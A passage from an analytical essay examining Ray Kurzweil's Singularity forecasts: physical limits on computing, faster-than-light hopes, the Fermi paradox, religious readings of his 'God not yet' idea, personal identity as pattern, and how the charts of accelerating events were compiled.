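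Kurzweil also considers a cooler machine made of ordinary atoms, and estimates its speed from a one-kilogram rock. The rock has about 10²⁵ atoms, and he credits them with at least 10²⁷ bits of information, each changing 10¹⁵ times a second, which makes 10⁴² changes per second. These changes accomplish nothing in a rock, but he reasons that if engineers could organise them, a kilogram could do in ten microseconds the thinking that ten billion brains do in ten thousand years. His figure assumes about a hundred bits per atom. For a computer whose bits are single atomic nuclei, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* puts the limit from Lloyd's kind of reasoning at 10⁴⁰.

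Kurzweil argues that the cool machine would need very little power. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that a computer has to give off heat only when it loses information, for example by erasing a bit. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle carry out any calculation without losing information, by keeping its intermediate results and then running backwards to clear them. But correcting an error does erase information, and Kurzweil accepts that this sets a minimum energy requirement. He notes that with one error in every 10¹⁰ operations, the requirement falls by a factor of 10¹⁰.

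That reduction is far too small to keep the kilogram cool. At 10⁴² operations per second, it leaves 10³² errors to correct every second. By Landauer's formula, erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the machine would give off about 300 gigawatts, the output of some 300 large power stations. To stay below 100 watts, it could make no more than one error in about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Kurzweil also describes Zeus, a computer heavier than Earth whose design was analysed by the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg. Zeus can perform at most 2.6 × 10³² erasures per second. At the error rate Kurzweil uses as an illustration, one of his kilograms would need more than a third of that.

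Kurzweil hopes that later engineers will also build computers from particles smaller than atoms, although he leaves these out of his projections. His book includes an exchange with Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* laid the foundations of nanotechnology. Drexler doubts that structures that small could exist without the enormous pressures inside a collapsed star, and Kurzweil replies that he has pencilled him in to solve the problem in 2072.

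### From the solar system to the universe

Kurzweil extends his estimate for one kilogram of matter to the solar system by multiplying by mass. The solar system contains about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, nearly all of it in the Sun, which gives an upper bound of about 10⁸⁰ calculations per second. He then supposes that civilisation uses 0.05 percent of this mass, which yields 10⁶⁹ calculations per second from cold computing and 10⁷⁷ from hot computing.

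The fraction amounts to 10²⁷ kilograms. By Kurzweil's own figures, that is almost six times the mass of everything heavier than hydrogen and helium in the solar system outside the Sun, which is 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms. Engineers would therefore have to build most of the computers out of those two gases or mine the Sun.

The detailed designs Kurzweil cites are also much slower. Zeus would reach 10⁶¹ calculations per second, which per kilogram is about a millionth of his cold estimate. Another design, Uranos, develops the physicist Freeman Dyson's idea of surrounding a star with shells that collect its light. It uses nested shells, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. Uranos would use about 10²⁴ kilograms and reach 10⁵¹ calculations per second. If Kurzweil's growth curve holds, a ceiling a million times lower would bring saturation forward by only about seven years, because the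 curve rises so steeply around 2100.

Kurzweil's book gives the universe's maximum computing speed as 10⁹⁰ calculations per second and attributes the figure to Lloyd. But Lloyd calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits in its entire history. Averaged over the universe's age, this is more than 10¹⁰² operations per second, so the book's figure is at least a trillion times too low. In his 2002 talk, Kurzweil had used 10⁹⁰ as a number of bits, in agreement with Lloyd.

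This error, too, makes little difference to the dates. On the curve Kurzweil fitted to his 49 machines, a trillion dollars' worth of computers would reach 10⁹⁰ calculations per second in about 2123 and 10¹⁰² in about 2133. The 2123 date shows how far he has extended the curve beyond its data. Light that left the solar system in 2100 would have passed only the nearest stars by 2123, but on the curve, computing would have grown in that time from the capacity of one solar system to that of the universe. The curve can hold that long only if something travels much faster than light.

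### If nothing travels faster than light

Kurzweil proposes launching swarms of many trillions of self-replicating robots, instead of people, at close to the speed of light. Each robot would be a few thousandths of a millimetre across. A few would land on a suitable planet, find carbon and other materials, and build copies of themselves. They could then receive the rest of their software by transmission. This avoids accelerating fragile passengers, and a swarm could still succeed after losing most of its robots on the way.

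Kurzweil (2005) still hopes to get around the speed of light, and he chose this as his unproved belief in *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?*. He doesn't rely on quantum entanglement, in which measurements on two distant particles give matching results at once. He correctly explains that the results are random, so nobody can use them to send a message.

One of Kurzweil's hopes is that the speed of light can change. Two physicists at Los Alamos studied the remains of a natural nuclear reactor that ran in West Africa two billion years ago. They concluded that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, had since fallen by 4.5 parts in 100 million. If a change in the speed of light was responsible, light now travels about 13 metres per second faster than it did then. But the fine-structure constant also depends on other constants, so the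 speed of light may not have changed. Kurzweil says the finding needs checking, and argues that engineers are good at magnifying small effects, such as the slight difference in air pressure above and below a wing that led to aviation. For light to cross ten billion light-years in a century, though, engineers would have to make it a hundred million times faster.

His other hope is wormholes, which are tunnels that would connect distant parts of space. In 1988 the physicist Kip Thorne and his students Michael Morris and Ulvi Yurtsever described how engineers might enlarge a microscopic wormhole and carry one end to another star. In Thorne's example, a rocket takes that end to Vega, 25 light-years away, at 99.995 percent of the speed of light. The trip lasts 25 years by clocks on Earth but three months by those on the rocket. Since the two ends of the wormhole keep the same time, somebody on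 Earth could step through to Vega after three months.

*Wormholes, Time Machines, and the Weak Energy Condition* (1988) discusses two difficulties with the scheme. A wormhole whose ends have aged differently might allow travel into the past, and holding one open takes more negative energy than anyone knows how to produce. Kurzweil calls faster-than-light expansion speculative, but says he would bet on civilisation achieving it within a couple of hundred years.

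He also accepts that if he loses the bet, saturation would take billions of years and the exponential growth of computing would end in the 22nd century. From then on, the amount of matter within reach would grow roughly with the volume of a sphere whose radius increases at the speed of light. Each doubling would take longer than the last. A sphere that has been growing for a thousand years needs another 260 years to double in volume, while one that has been growing for a million years needs another 260,000. Growth would therefore slow in the sixth epoch, contrary to the pattern Kurzweil finds in the other five.

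Intelligence from Earth would also never fill the universe, because the expansion of space is speeding up and distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), calculated that a signal leaving today could reach only places now within about 16.5 billion light-years. The observable universe extends about 46 billion light-years from Earth, so the part we can still affect is less than 5 percent of its volume.

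Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013) that probes could reach about 4 billion galaxies at 99 percent of the speed of light, but only about 116 million at half the speed of light. They also argued that a civilisation could launch these probes using the resources of a single solar system, which supports Kurzweil's view that small machines could spread very widely. Thorne's scheme would not extend the probes' range, because a rocket must first deliver the far end of the wormhole. Only natural wormholes that already lead further could extend it.

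### Why Kurzweil thinks we are alone

If civilisations expand this quickly, any that are older than ours should be easy to see. Kurzweil once shared the usual assumption behind SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that with so many stars there must be many civilisations, but by 2001 he had changed his mind. He reasoned that many civilisations would have arisen at different times over billions of years, so nearly all of those ahead of us would be far ahead. He also thought that a civilisation with radio could command power on the scale of its star within a century or two, and would soon begin to expand at close to the speed of light. Since we see no sign of any others, he concluded that there are probably none and that ours is "in the lead".

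Other civilisations might have destroyed themselves or decided to hide. Kurzweil answers that among billions of civilisations, some would surely be exceptions. This is persuasive if each civilisation's fate is independent of the others', but less so if something leads them all to the same outcome. The futurist John Smart, for example, has suggested that advanced civilisations always eventually create a new universe and leave this one. Kurzweil reports the idea but gives no specific reason to reject it.

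The argument also assumes that the law of accelerating returns holds on other planets. The quiet sky is evidence against civilisations being common and also soon expanding at enormous speed. Kurzweil still holds that they expand this way, so he concludes that they are not common. Someone who doubts his law could instead suppose that technological growth usually levels off, in which case the galaxy could contain plenty of civilisations that stay at home.

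There is hardly any independent evidence on how common civilisations are. The Drake equation estimates their number by multiplying the number of stars in the galaxy by a series of factors, such as the fraction of suitable planets where life begins. Using optimistic guesses for these factors, Kurzweil calculates that there are 1,250,000 civilisations that use radio. With more conservative guesses, he gets 1.25.

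Sandberg, Drexler and Ord showed in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) why single guesses mislead. Suppose the chance that a star hosts a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each gives 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, so an empty galaxy seems almost impossible. But if several factors happen to be small, their product is tiny, and about a fifth of such galaxies turn out empty. Applying this method to the real uncertainties, they put the chance that we are alone at between 53 and 99.6 percent for our galaxy and between 39 and 85 percent for the observable universe. These results make Kurzweil's conclusion plausible without relying on his law, though at the 39 percent estimate, other civilisations would more likely than not exist somewhere in the observable universe.

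Kurzweil concedes that our civilisation seems very unlikely to be the first. He appeals to the anthropic principle, saying that if we weren't here, we wouldn't be noticing it. This explains why we find ourselves on a planet with intelligent life, but not why nobody came before us, since the second civilisation in a universe could also notice that it exists.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by the economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues, models "grabby" civilisations, which expand rapidly and prevent new ones from arising in the space they occupy. New civilisations can therefore appear only where no grabby one has yet arrived. They are unlikely to see one coming, because light from a civilisation expanding at nearly the speed of light arrives only shortly before the civilisation does. Hanson and his colleagues estimated that grabby civilisations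 already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume and that our descendants could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions, including how many improbable steps life must take to reach our level.

In this model we are not in the lead, even though the sky looks empty. Kurzweil considers civilisations whose light has yet to reach us, but he says only that SETI would fail to find them. That is true, but those civilisations would still be ahead of us and would leave our descendants only part of the universe.

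### What it would mean for the universe to wake up

Kurzweil already counts the activity inside a rock as computation, so what he calls the universe "waking up" has to involve more than computing. Lloyd likewise describes most of the universe as computing only its own evolution. Kurzweil wants to add intelligence, meaning that the computation does something useful. Whether waking up would also involve experience is a separate question, because a calculator can do useful arithmetic without, as far as anyone knows, feeling anything.

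In a conversation with Bill Gates that he includes in the 2005 book, Kurzweil says that a universe saturated with intelligence will be conscious, and he gives this a religious meaning. He asks why a machine that reproduced everything that happens in a human brain and body, and then greatly expanded it, wouldn't be conscious. That is a fair question about a close copy of a brain, but it gives less support to the claim that the universe will be conscious in Epoch Six, when engineers would arrange matter to compute as efficiently as possible. They might leave out whatever in brains produces experience, which Kurzweil doesn't identify.

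Kurzweil holds that no objective test can settle whether something is conscious, since instruments can measure only a thing's behaviour and how its parts work. He predicts that people will come to accept machines as conscious because the machines will be so persuasive, but he calls this a political and psychological prediction, not a philosophical argument. An outside observer could therefore confirm that matter had become intelligent without knowing whether it was conscious.

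Whether the sixth epoch would be good depends largely on whether its machines would be conscious. Kurzweil treats consciousness as the foundation of morality and writes that a world without subjective experience "may as well not exist". By that standard, a universe full of intelligent machines that felt nothing would be worth no more than a universe of rocks, and it would be a terrible loss if the machines had replaced people. Their knowledge wouldn't give the universe value either, because Kurzweil tells Gates that knowledge is information that has meaning for conscious entities.

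The phrase also suggests that the universe would become a single mind. In his 2002 talk, Kurzweil left open whether there would be one being or many, but many seems much more likely if the speed of light is a firm limit. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a thought involving all of a galaxy-sized mind would take at least that long.

### Whether the universe has a destiny

Kurzweil calls Epoch Six the universe's destiny, and in the 2005 book he writes that the universe's purpose is to move toward greater intelligence and knowledge. The objection is that this reads a purpose into physics. The laws of nature describe how matter behaves. They led to brains on at least one planet, but it doesn't follow that they exist for the sake of brains or that brains must fill the cosmos.

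Kurzweil had replied to this in 2001, writing that words such as "destiny" are "observations about the end result, not the basis for these predictions". His predictions rest on economics. Companies make their machines more intelligent because customers pay for it, and he says stopping them would mean repealing capitalism.

This is a good answer for the coming decades but not for Epoch Six. A company that sent robots to the Andromeda galaxy would wait about five million years to hear back, and no investor would pay for that. Kurzweil's other reason for expansion is that once intelligence has saturated its surroundings, it can keep evolving only by expanding. But it might stop evolving. He said in 2002 that the beings of that time could decide whether to keep expanding, and his 2005 book calls the fate of the universe "a decision yet to be made". If they can decide against it, intelligence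 won't necessarily fill the universe.

In 2005 Kurzweil went further than his earlier reply and suggested how a universe might come to favour intelligence. He begins with the physicist Lee Smolin's theory that universes reproduce through black holes. Universes that make many black holes have more offspring, so they become common. Kurzweil adds that a well-organised black hole would be the most powerful computer possible for its size, provided that results can get out of it, as Stephen Hawking conceded in 2004. He concludes that selecting universes for black holes amounts to selecting them for intelligence.

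Selection of this sort could give the universe something like a purpose without anyone having intended it, as natural selection gives an eye a function. But nobody has observed another universe, and Kurzweil finds it hard to imagine how to test such theories. His conclusion also doesn't follow from Smolin's theory. Selection in that theory depends on how many black holes a universe makes, so black holes that compute nothing useful, which Kurzweil says is most of them, count as much as intelligent ones.

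## God, transcendence and whether the new minds would be human

If universes evolved to favour intelligence, they did so without a designer. Kurzweil still includes God in his account, but as something that intelligent beings will bring about at the end of cosmic history.

### Many paths to the truth

Kurzweil's parents, artists who had fled the Holocaust, wanted him to have a less provincial religious upbringing, and he received it in a Unitarian church. He recalls studying each religion for six months by going to its services, reading its books and talking with its leaders. The theme was "many paths to the truth", and he came to think the basic truths were deep enough to outweigh the contradictions between traditions.

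Kurzweil says the religion he was really raised with was "veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas". His grandfather, who had fled Europe in 1938, went back for a visit and was allowed to hold original manuscripts by Leonardo da Vinci, which he described as if he had touched the work of God.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil describes spiritual experience as the feeling of going beyond one's everyday physical and mortal limits to sense a deeper reality. He expects scientists to find the brain activity that accompanies such experiences, after which people could bring on the experiences at will and intensify them. He also expects machines modelled on human thinking to say that they have spiritual experiences, and to pray and meditate in "real and virtual houses of worship". *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis* (Cannon, 2014) collects the main passages.

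Finding the brain activity behind a sense of God would not show whether the person had sensed anything real. Similarly, a device might give someone the feeling of having solved an equation without giving them the solution. Kurzweil partly avoids this problem by also counting consciousness itself as spiritual, regardless of what one is conscious of, so a machine would be spiritual if it were conscious.

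By 2005 Kurzweil had connected spirituality to the direction of evolution. He writes that evolution moves toward greater complexity, elegance, knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love. Monotheistic religions describe God as having these qualities without limit. He concludes that "evolution moves inexorably toward this conception of God, although never quite reaching this ideal". He made the same argument when speaking to the Academy of Achievement, an organisation that interviews prominent people, and called the growth of technology "fundamentally a spiritual process".

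A mind that knows a billion times as much as ours still falls infinitely short of God's infinite knowledge. Kurzweil can therefore claim only that evolution moves in God's direction, not that the gap is closing. The physics he relies on also limits computing within the solar system.

### The God that does not exist yet

Kurzweil's remark that God does not exist "yet" goes back to the conversation with Bill Gates in his 2005 book. In the acknowledgements, Kurzweil thanks Gates for permission to include the dialogue and for ideas that Kurzweil worked into it. The conversation may not be a transcript, since other dialogues in the book feature Charles Darwin, Sigmund Freud and an invented woman called Molly.

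Gates says he agrees with Kurzweil 99 percent, but calls Kurzweil's optimism "almost a religious faith". Kurzweil replies that "we need a new religion". He says the old ones mainly served to rationalise death when people could do little else about it. He would keep their respect for human consciousness, which Gates identifies with the Golden Rule, and add a principle from the arts and sciences, the importance of knowledge. Gates thinks the new religion needs a charismatic leader. Kurzweil considers that part of the old model, and they joke about a charismatic operating system instead.

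Gates then asks whether this religion has a God. "Not yet, but there will be," Kurzweil answers, meaning the awakened universe of Epoch Six. According to Skepticblog's *The Immortalist* (2011), the 2009 documentary about him, *Transcendent Man*, ends with Kurzweil asking whether God exists and answering, "I would say, 'Not yet.'"

Kurzweil tells Molly that people use the word "God" for too many incompatible things for anyone to believe in all of them, so he proposes to let it mean the universe. Believing in God then requires only believing that the universe exists, which he calls his one leap of faith. He also expects the universe to wake up, but he calls this "an informed understanding" based on science. Molly points out that this reverses the idea of a creator who started everything and then withdrew, because Kurzweil's universe becomes conscious at the end.

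This explanation uses "God" for two different things, the present universe and a future one. The present universe is not conscious as a whole, so few worshippers would recognise it as God. The future one might be conscious, but science alone can't support that expectation if, as Kurzweil holds, no measurement can detect consciousness. Even if the universe did wake up, it would not have created the world or heard the prayers of anyone who lived before then.

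William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher known for defending intelligent design, objected to this kind of spirituality in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002), a book of exchanges between Kurzweil and his critics. Dembski argues that people long for freedom, immortality and the direct vision of God, and that matter in motion can't satisfy these longings. He defines a machine as nothing more than its physical parts and their interactions. If God acted on one, something beyond its parts would have changed it, and it would no longer be a machine. A machine could therefore find God only by its own efforts, which Dembski calls "an impoverished view of spirituality".

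Kurzweil replies that Dembski assumes his conclusion by allowing God to commune with people but ruling out machines by definition. This is a good answer, because if the human brain is also entirely physical, Dembski's argument cuts people off from God too. So Dembski must first show that the brain is more than physical. Kurzweil says that if Dembski's "extramaterial stuff" exists, he would like to know where to get some. He also expects longings to arise in any system as complex as a brain.

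Dembski is right that Kurzweil's spirituality gives believers no God to have a relationship with before Epoch Six. That could be acceptable to people who value religion for the qualities it praises, but not to those who value it as contact with a living God.

### A person as a pattern

Kurzweil's hopes for human beings depend on what he thinks a person is. He rejects "materialist" and calls himself a "patternist", meaning that he regards patterns of information as the fundamental reality. He uses "transcendence" to mean going beyond, as paint does when someone arranges it into art, or as a pile of components does when it becomes a working machine. He describes money as a vast pattern of agreements and expectations, and "Ray Kurzweil" as a smaller pattern that has persisted so far.

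He supports this view by pointing out that the body constantly replaces its material. The filaments in a neuron's branches last about forty seconds, and the proteins that power its connections about an hour. He concludes that he is made of completely different matter than he was a month ago, and compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks. He overstates the turnover, because most neurons keep much of their DNA for life. But a person does survive losing a lot of their material, which is enough to make patternism plausible.

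Kurzweil then raises a difficulty for his own view. Suppose engineers scan him while he sleeps and build a perfect copy. In the morning they tell him that he now has a more durable body and they no longer need the old one. He would object, because he is still in the old body. He may not have known about the copy, and its experiences start to differ from his as soon as it exists. The copy, "Ray 2", is therefore someone else. Destroying the original would kill Kurzweil, even if nobody else could tell.

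Suppose surgeons replace a small part of Kurzweil's brain with an electronic equivalent. People with implants for deafness or Parkinson's disease already have something similar, and they are still themselves. The surgeons then replace one part after another until nothing biological remains. Kurzweil never seems to disappear during the process. Yet the outcome is the same as if engineers had made a copy, Ray 2, and destroyed the original, so Kurzweil concludes that gradual replacement would also be the end of him. But his body already replaces its material gradually. If gradual replacement is fatal, he must constantly be giving way to somebody else who resembles him.

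Kurzweil wants to say that a person is a pattern, that a perfect copy has the same pattern, and that the copy is a different person. These claims can't all be true unless "pattern" means more than an arrangement at one moment. He doesn't resolve this. One version of his argument ends with "Well, you see the problem", and in his 2005 book he says he remains a patternist despite the dilemmas.

Kurzweil wrongly infers from the identical outcome that the original person must have met the same fate. A football club can replace all its players over twenty years and still be the same club. If a rival signed an exact double of every player in one afternoon, the two would have identical teams but still be different clubs. A club's identity depends partly on its history, and a person's may too. Gradual replacement could then preserve Kurzweil even though copying would not. His description of himself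 as a pattern "that persists in time" is compatible with this answer, but the answer requires him to accept that two people can have the same pattern.

This matters for Kurzweil's plans to bring back the dead, which the science writer Adam Becker describes in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter published in 2025. Kurzweil was 22 when his father, a conductor, died of a heart attack. He has kept fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and other papers. He expects an AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew his father, and produce a program that talks as his father did. Kurzweil admits one could argue that the program would not be his father, but thinks it could be more like his father "than my father would be, were he to live".

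By Kurzweil's argument about copying, the program would be a second person. It would be a much rougher copy than Ray 2, because nobody scanned the original brain. The same problem affects his fallback plan for himself, in which future machines would use his frozen body and belongings to bring back a version of him. He accepts in his 2005 book that many proposed methods of reviving frozen people would produce "Ray 2". Such a copy might comfort a grieving son but would not help the person who had died.

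### Merger or replacement

Kurzweil says the Singularity will produce "a world that is still human but that transcends our biological roots". He dislikes the word "posthuman" because he sees nowhere to draw the line. To him, someone with a bionic heart is still human, and so is someone with a neural implant or two. He asks whether ten microscopic robots in the brain would change that, or 500 million, and whether we should set the boundary at 650 million.

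This shows that the boundary is vague, but the two sides can still differ greatly. We can tell a bald man from one with a full head of hair, even though no single hair separates them.

Kurzweil thinks that humans by nature try to push past the limits of their bodies and minds, and that whatever belongs to a civilisation that does this will still be human. That definition is too broad, because it would include machines that had killed everyone on Earth and were now colonising the galaxy, extending their reach further than people ever had. It also seems to exclude a human society content with its limits. To rule out the machines, Kurzweil needs the new minds to be a continuation of people who exist now, which the merger is supposed to ensure.

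The philosopher Nicholas Agar disputes this in *Humanity's End* (2010). He argues that people who enhanced themselves far beyond present human abilities would no longer be human, and would lose experiences and commitments that give human lives their value. A future could be excellent for such beings even if humans had no reason to want it for themselves.

Agar also adapts Pascal's wager to replacing brains with machines. Nobody can be certain that an electronic mind would be conscious. If it isn't, people who replace their brains with one will die and leave convincing imitations behind. If it is, they gain extra abilities, but by then medicine may offer them long and healthy lives without the risk. Agar concludes that refusing is the better bet, even for someone who thinks electronic minds are probably conscious.

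The wager is persuasive for a healthy person with good alternatives, but weaker for someone who will otherwise die next month and has much less to lose. On Kurzweil's gradual route, nobody would have to stake everything on one operation, but the stakes would rise with every addition. He expects that by the 2040s the machine part of a merged mind will be billions of times more capable than the biological part, and he asks whether we will still link our consciousness to the biological part. Someone with such a mind would need to know whether switching off the brain meant losing a negligible fraction of their mind or all of their experience.

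If people who entered the merger kept their memories, characters and experience, it would matter little whether biologists called them a new species. If only human knowledge and abilities survived, the machines would have replaced humanity, however gradually. We can't tell from Kurzweil's arguments about vague boundaries which would occur.

He also accepts that the merger is temporary. He tells Gates that "we'll merge with it first", after which the nonbiological part will predominate. In his chapter on the dangers of technology, he writes that this merged era will eventually give way to a "postbiological" one, and he hopes that human values will still have influence then. His main strategy is to encourage liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in today's society, so that future minds will inherit them. He concedes that this is vague and "not foolproof". Whether Epoch Five is continuous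 with humanity therefore depends partly on what people do.

### The Rapture and the charge of religion

Critics most often compare the Singularity to the Rapture, when some Christians expect Jesus to return and take believers to heaven without their dying. The technology writer Kevin Kelly sets out the parallels in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. Both are expected soon, and both would give people repaired bodies, intact minds and eternal life. To benefit from the Singularity, Kelly writes, "all you have to do is live long enough".

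Kurzweil's health advice makes the parallel closer. He recommends using today's medicine to survive until biotechnology can do more, and then using biotechnology to survive until nanotechnology arrives. In 2005 he warned that most baby boomers would not make it because they did not know how to slow their ageing. At 61, he was taking 150 pills a day, according to *Rolling Stone*'s *When Humans & Machines Merge*. The same article quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier calling the Singularity "a new religion", and a "particularly kooky" one.

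In Kurzweil's account, however, nobody judges the dead and no God intervenes. He expects the technology to become cheap enough for almost everyone, whatever they believe. He promises that people will live as long as they want, which he distinguishes from living forever. He also specifies mechanisms and dates for his forecasts, so observers can check whether the necessary machines have arrived.

The science journalist John Horgan, in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, used the phrase "rapture of the geeks" and likened the 2008 Singularity Summit, where he had debated Kurzweil, to a revival meeting. He was partly answering the argument that the Singularity is credible because so many accomplished people take it seriously. Horgan says he knows smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and their faith doesn't make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible. He is right that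 the support of accomplished people is poor evidence. But a forecast isn't false because it resembles a religious hope, just as human flight wasn't impossible because people had dreamed of it long before anyone built an aeroplane.

Kurzweil responded in 2005 to the charge that his views were religious, after the writer George Gilder had called them "a substitute vision" for people who have lost their faith. He says he began studying technology trends to time his inventions, not to find an alternative to religion, and only later saw that the trends had implications for mortality and the purpose of life. He therefore considers his position a matter of understanding rather than faith.

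Becker explains Kurzweil's motives differently, saying that his father's death first led him to explore what future technology might do. Both explanations could be true, since the charts he made as a businessman might also have gained a personal meaning because of his grief. Neither explanation shows whether the charts are right, but a strong wish to defeat death is a reason to look closely at any forecast that immortality will arrive within the forecaster's lifetime.

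In *Transcendent Man*, Kurzweil points out the resemblance to religion. According to Skepticblog, he lists a profound transformation, eternal life and bringing back the dead, and says the likeness is "not accidental" because these have always been humanity's goals. This is a better reply than denying the resemblance, because if people everywhere fear death, a priest and an engineer could arrive at similar hopes independently.

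### Older stories of a universe made divine

Some scholars think Kurzweil did inherit his story. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compares it in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) with ancient Jewish and Christian writings such as the Book of Revelation, in which God will end a world where good people suffer and give the faithful glorified bodies in a purified new one. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec likewise expect people to escape the weaknesses of the body and live in a transformed world. The comparison works well for bodies but less well for evil. Kurzweil sees the limits of biology as the main obstacle to a better world, whereas the ancient writers saw wickedness that God had to defeat.

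Zimmerman (2008), in *The Singularity*, finds the closest Christian parallel to Kurzweil's account in theosis, the teaching that human beings can become like God. In this teaching, God became human in Jesus so that humans could share in divine life, and St Paul expected the rest of creation to be freed from decay along with them. The German philosopher Hegel, who had studied Lutheran theology, held that God becomes fully conscious only through history, as humanity gradually comes to understand itself and the world. Zimmerman argues that Kurzweil tells a similar story, but with our more intelligent successors completing the process.

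The likeness to Hegel is strong, because in both accounts God becomes complete only through history. The likeness to theosis is weaker, as Zimmerman recognises. Paul's God exists from the beginning and gives people a share in the divine life that they could never gain by themselves, whereas Kurzweil expects engineers to produce it. Theosis also requires the belief that Jesus was God, which Unitarianism, the tradition Kurzweil grew up in, rejects. Zimmerman says that writers like Kurzweil draw on Christian tradition "wittingly or unwittingly", but the parallels alone can't establish that they did.

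Zimmerman's comparison with Hegel is more useful as a warning. Hegel excused great historical figures for trampling "many an innocent flower." Zimmerman worries that beings who believed they were completing the universe might excuse the extermination of humanity on similar grounds. Kurzweil's respect for consciousness would rule this out only if the new minds shared it.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, came closer to Kurzweil's last epoch. He believed that evolution was converging on an "Omega Point", where minds would be united with God. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, notes that both men describe humanity using science and civilisation to fill matter with mind. But in Teilhard's account God already exists and draws evolution forward, which gives a believer some reason to expect the Omega Point to arrive. Kurzweil relies only on past trends,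 which can stop.

All these accounts give humanity a central part in the history of the cosmos. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould had observed that scientific revolutions repeatedly undermine human arrogance. As Zimmerman reports, Kurzweil replied that "we are central, after all", because human brains and thumbs started the technological evolution that will eventually transform the universe. Humanity could be important for causing that transformation without being the purpose of the universe, and Becker accuses Kurzweil of finding a purpose in evolution where none exists.

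The story serves some of the purposes of a religion. In *A Better Life Through Information Technology?*, DeLashmutt groups Kurzweil with Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler because all three offer information technology as a remedy for the finitude of people and of the cosmos. Cannon goes further and treats Kurzweil as evidence that religion is evolving rather than dying out. He argues that Kurzweil became widely recognised as a thinker only after he began using religious language. One career is weak evidence for a claim about religion in general, and the same books also attracted readers with forecasts about computers. But Cannon is right that Kurzweil himself, not his critics, chose the religious language.

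### Whether evolution's direction is good

Kurzweil's idea of God gives the six epochs a moral direction. If evolution moves toward knowledge, beauty and love, then helping it along seems good. He calls freeing thought from its biological limits "an essentially spiritual undertaking". The argument works only if evolution does produce more of these qualities and there is a reason to think that what evolution produces is good.

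Kurzweil has measured the growth of computing, but he has no comparable measure for beauty or love. He also chooses which products of evolution to mention, and it is hard to see why only the attractive ones should count as evidence that evolution is moving toward God. Natural selection produced both parental care and parasites that eat their hosts alive. Technology has likewise increased the power to destroy along with the power to create. In his chapter on dangers, Kurzweil writes that technology "empowers both our creative and destructive natures", and that since the 1980s an ordinary college laboratory has had the means to create pathogens potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

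Even if everything evolution increased were attractive, the trend would not be what made those things good. If evolution had steadily produced more cruelty, Kurzweil would not conclude that cruelty was divine. He must already think that love and knowledge are good before he looks at the trend, and he can learn from it only how much of them to expect.

The two principles he gives Gates, respect for conscious beings and the value of knowledge, are a better foundation because they don't depend on where evolution is heading. But they can conflict. A civilisation might learn faster if it dismantled an inhabited planet to build computers, but respect for the inhabitants would count against doing so. The purpose Kurzweil gives the universe, greater intelligence and knowledge, is by itself no reason to spare them. He needs respect for conscious beings to override that purpose, so intelligence filling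 the universe is good only if it treats those beings well as it spreads.

Bess complains in *Appendix L* that Kurzweil's story is "missing a sense of the tragic". He argues that after Auschwitz and Hiroshima, nobody should speak confidently about humanity's glorious destiny. In October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev came close to a nuclear war that could have ended humanity's ascent. Bess thinks humanity probably has no fixed destiny, only hard choices that could go well or very badly. He adds that nobody can confirm or refute a purpose for all of history without standing outside it. He is right about that, but Kurzweil's dated predictions can be checked.

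Bess has identified a real problem in how the story handles suffering and death, though it would be unfair to say that Kurzweil ignores them. His family fled the Nazis, he calls death a tragedy, and he spends a whole chapter on how technology could kill enormous numbers of people. But he also notes that two world wars killed on the order of a hundred million people and "failed to make the slightest dent in the pace of technology trends". This may be correct as a statement about the charts, but a curve that a hundred million deaths leave unchanged does not measure anything those people lost, so the charts are little help in judging whether history has gone well.

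Gates raises the same issue when he tells Kurzweil that everything of value is fleeting. "Yes, but it gets replaced by something of even greater value," Kurzweil answers. That may be true of computers, whose owners lose nothing when a better one takes over the work, but it conflicts with what Kurzweil says about people. In the same chapter, he describes a person as a profound pattern that nobody yet knows how to back up, and calls losing one "the ultimate loss".

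## How the charts of accelerating events were made, 2002 to 2005

Kurzweil's claim that evolution has been speeding up since life began depends on four charts in the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. Two of them use data that Theodore Modis, a physicist and professional forecaster, had already collected. Modis wanted to know whether a single law has governed change since the Big Bang, and he later argued against the Singularity.

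### Thirteen lists of turning points

Modis began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics said the choice might be biased, so in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) he used thirteen lists that other people had drawn up. The longest was the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which scales the history of the universe to a single year and dates 47 events within it. Others came from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History, a biochemist's lecture notes and books on human fossils. Most of them covered only part of the universe's history.

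The Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer supplied a list of 25 milestones. Modis left out the last two, in which humans devastate the environment and then disappear, because they concerned the future. He compiled the thirteenth list himself, partly because he found that only Sagan's list dealt with the 20th century. He also added exact dates where a list lacked them.

Modis counted 302 events in the lists. (His appendix, which gives events with the same date a single entry, has 283 dated entries.) The lists often gave different dates for the same event, ranging from 13 to 20 billion years ago for the Big Bang and from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago for the control of fire. Modis therefore wanted a single "canonical" list that averaged out the differences.

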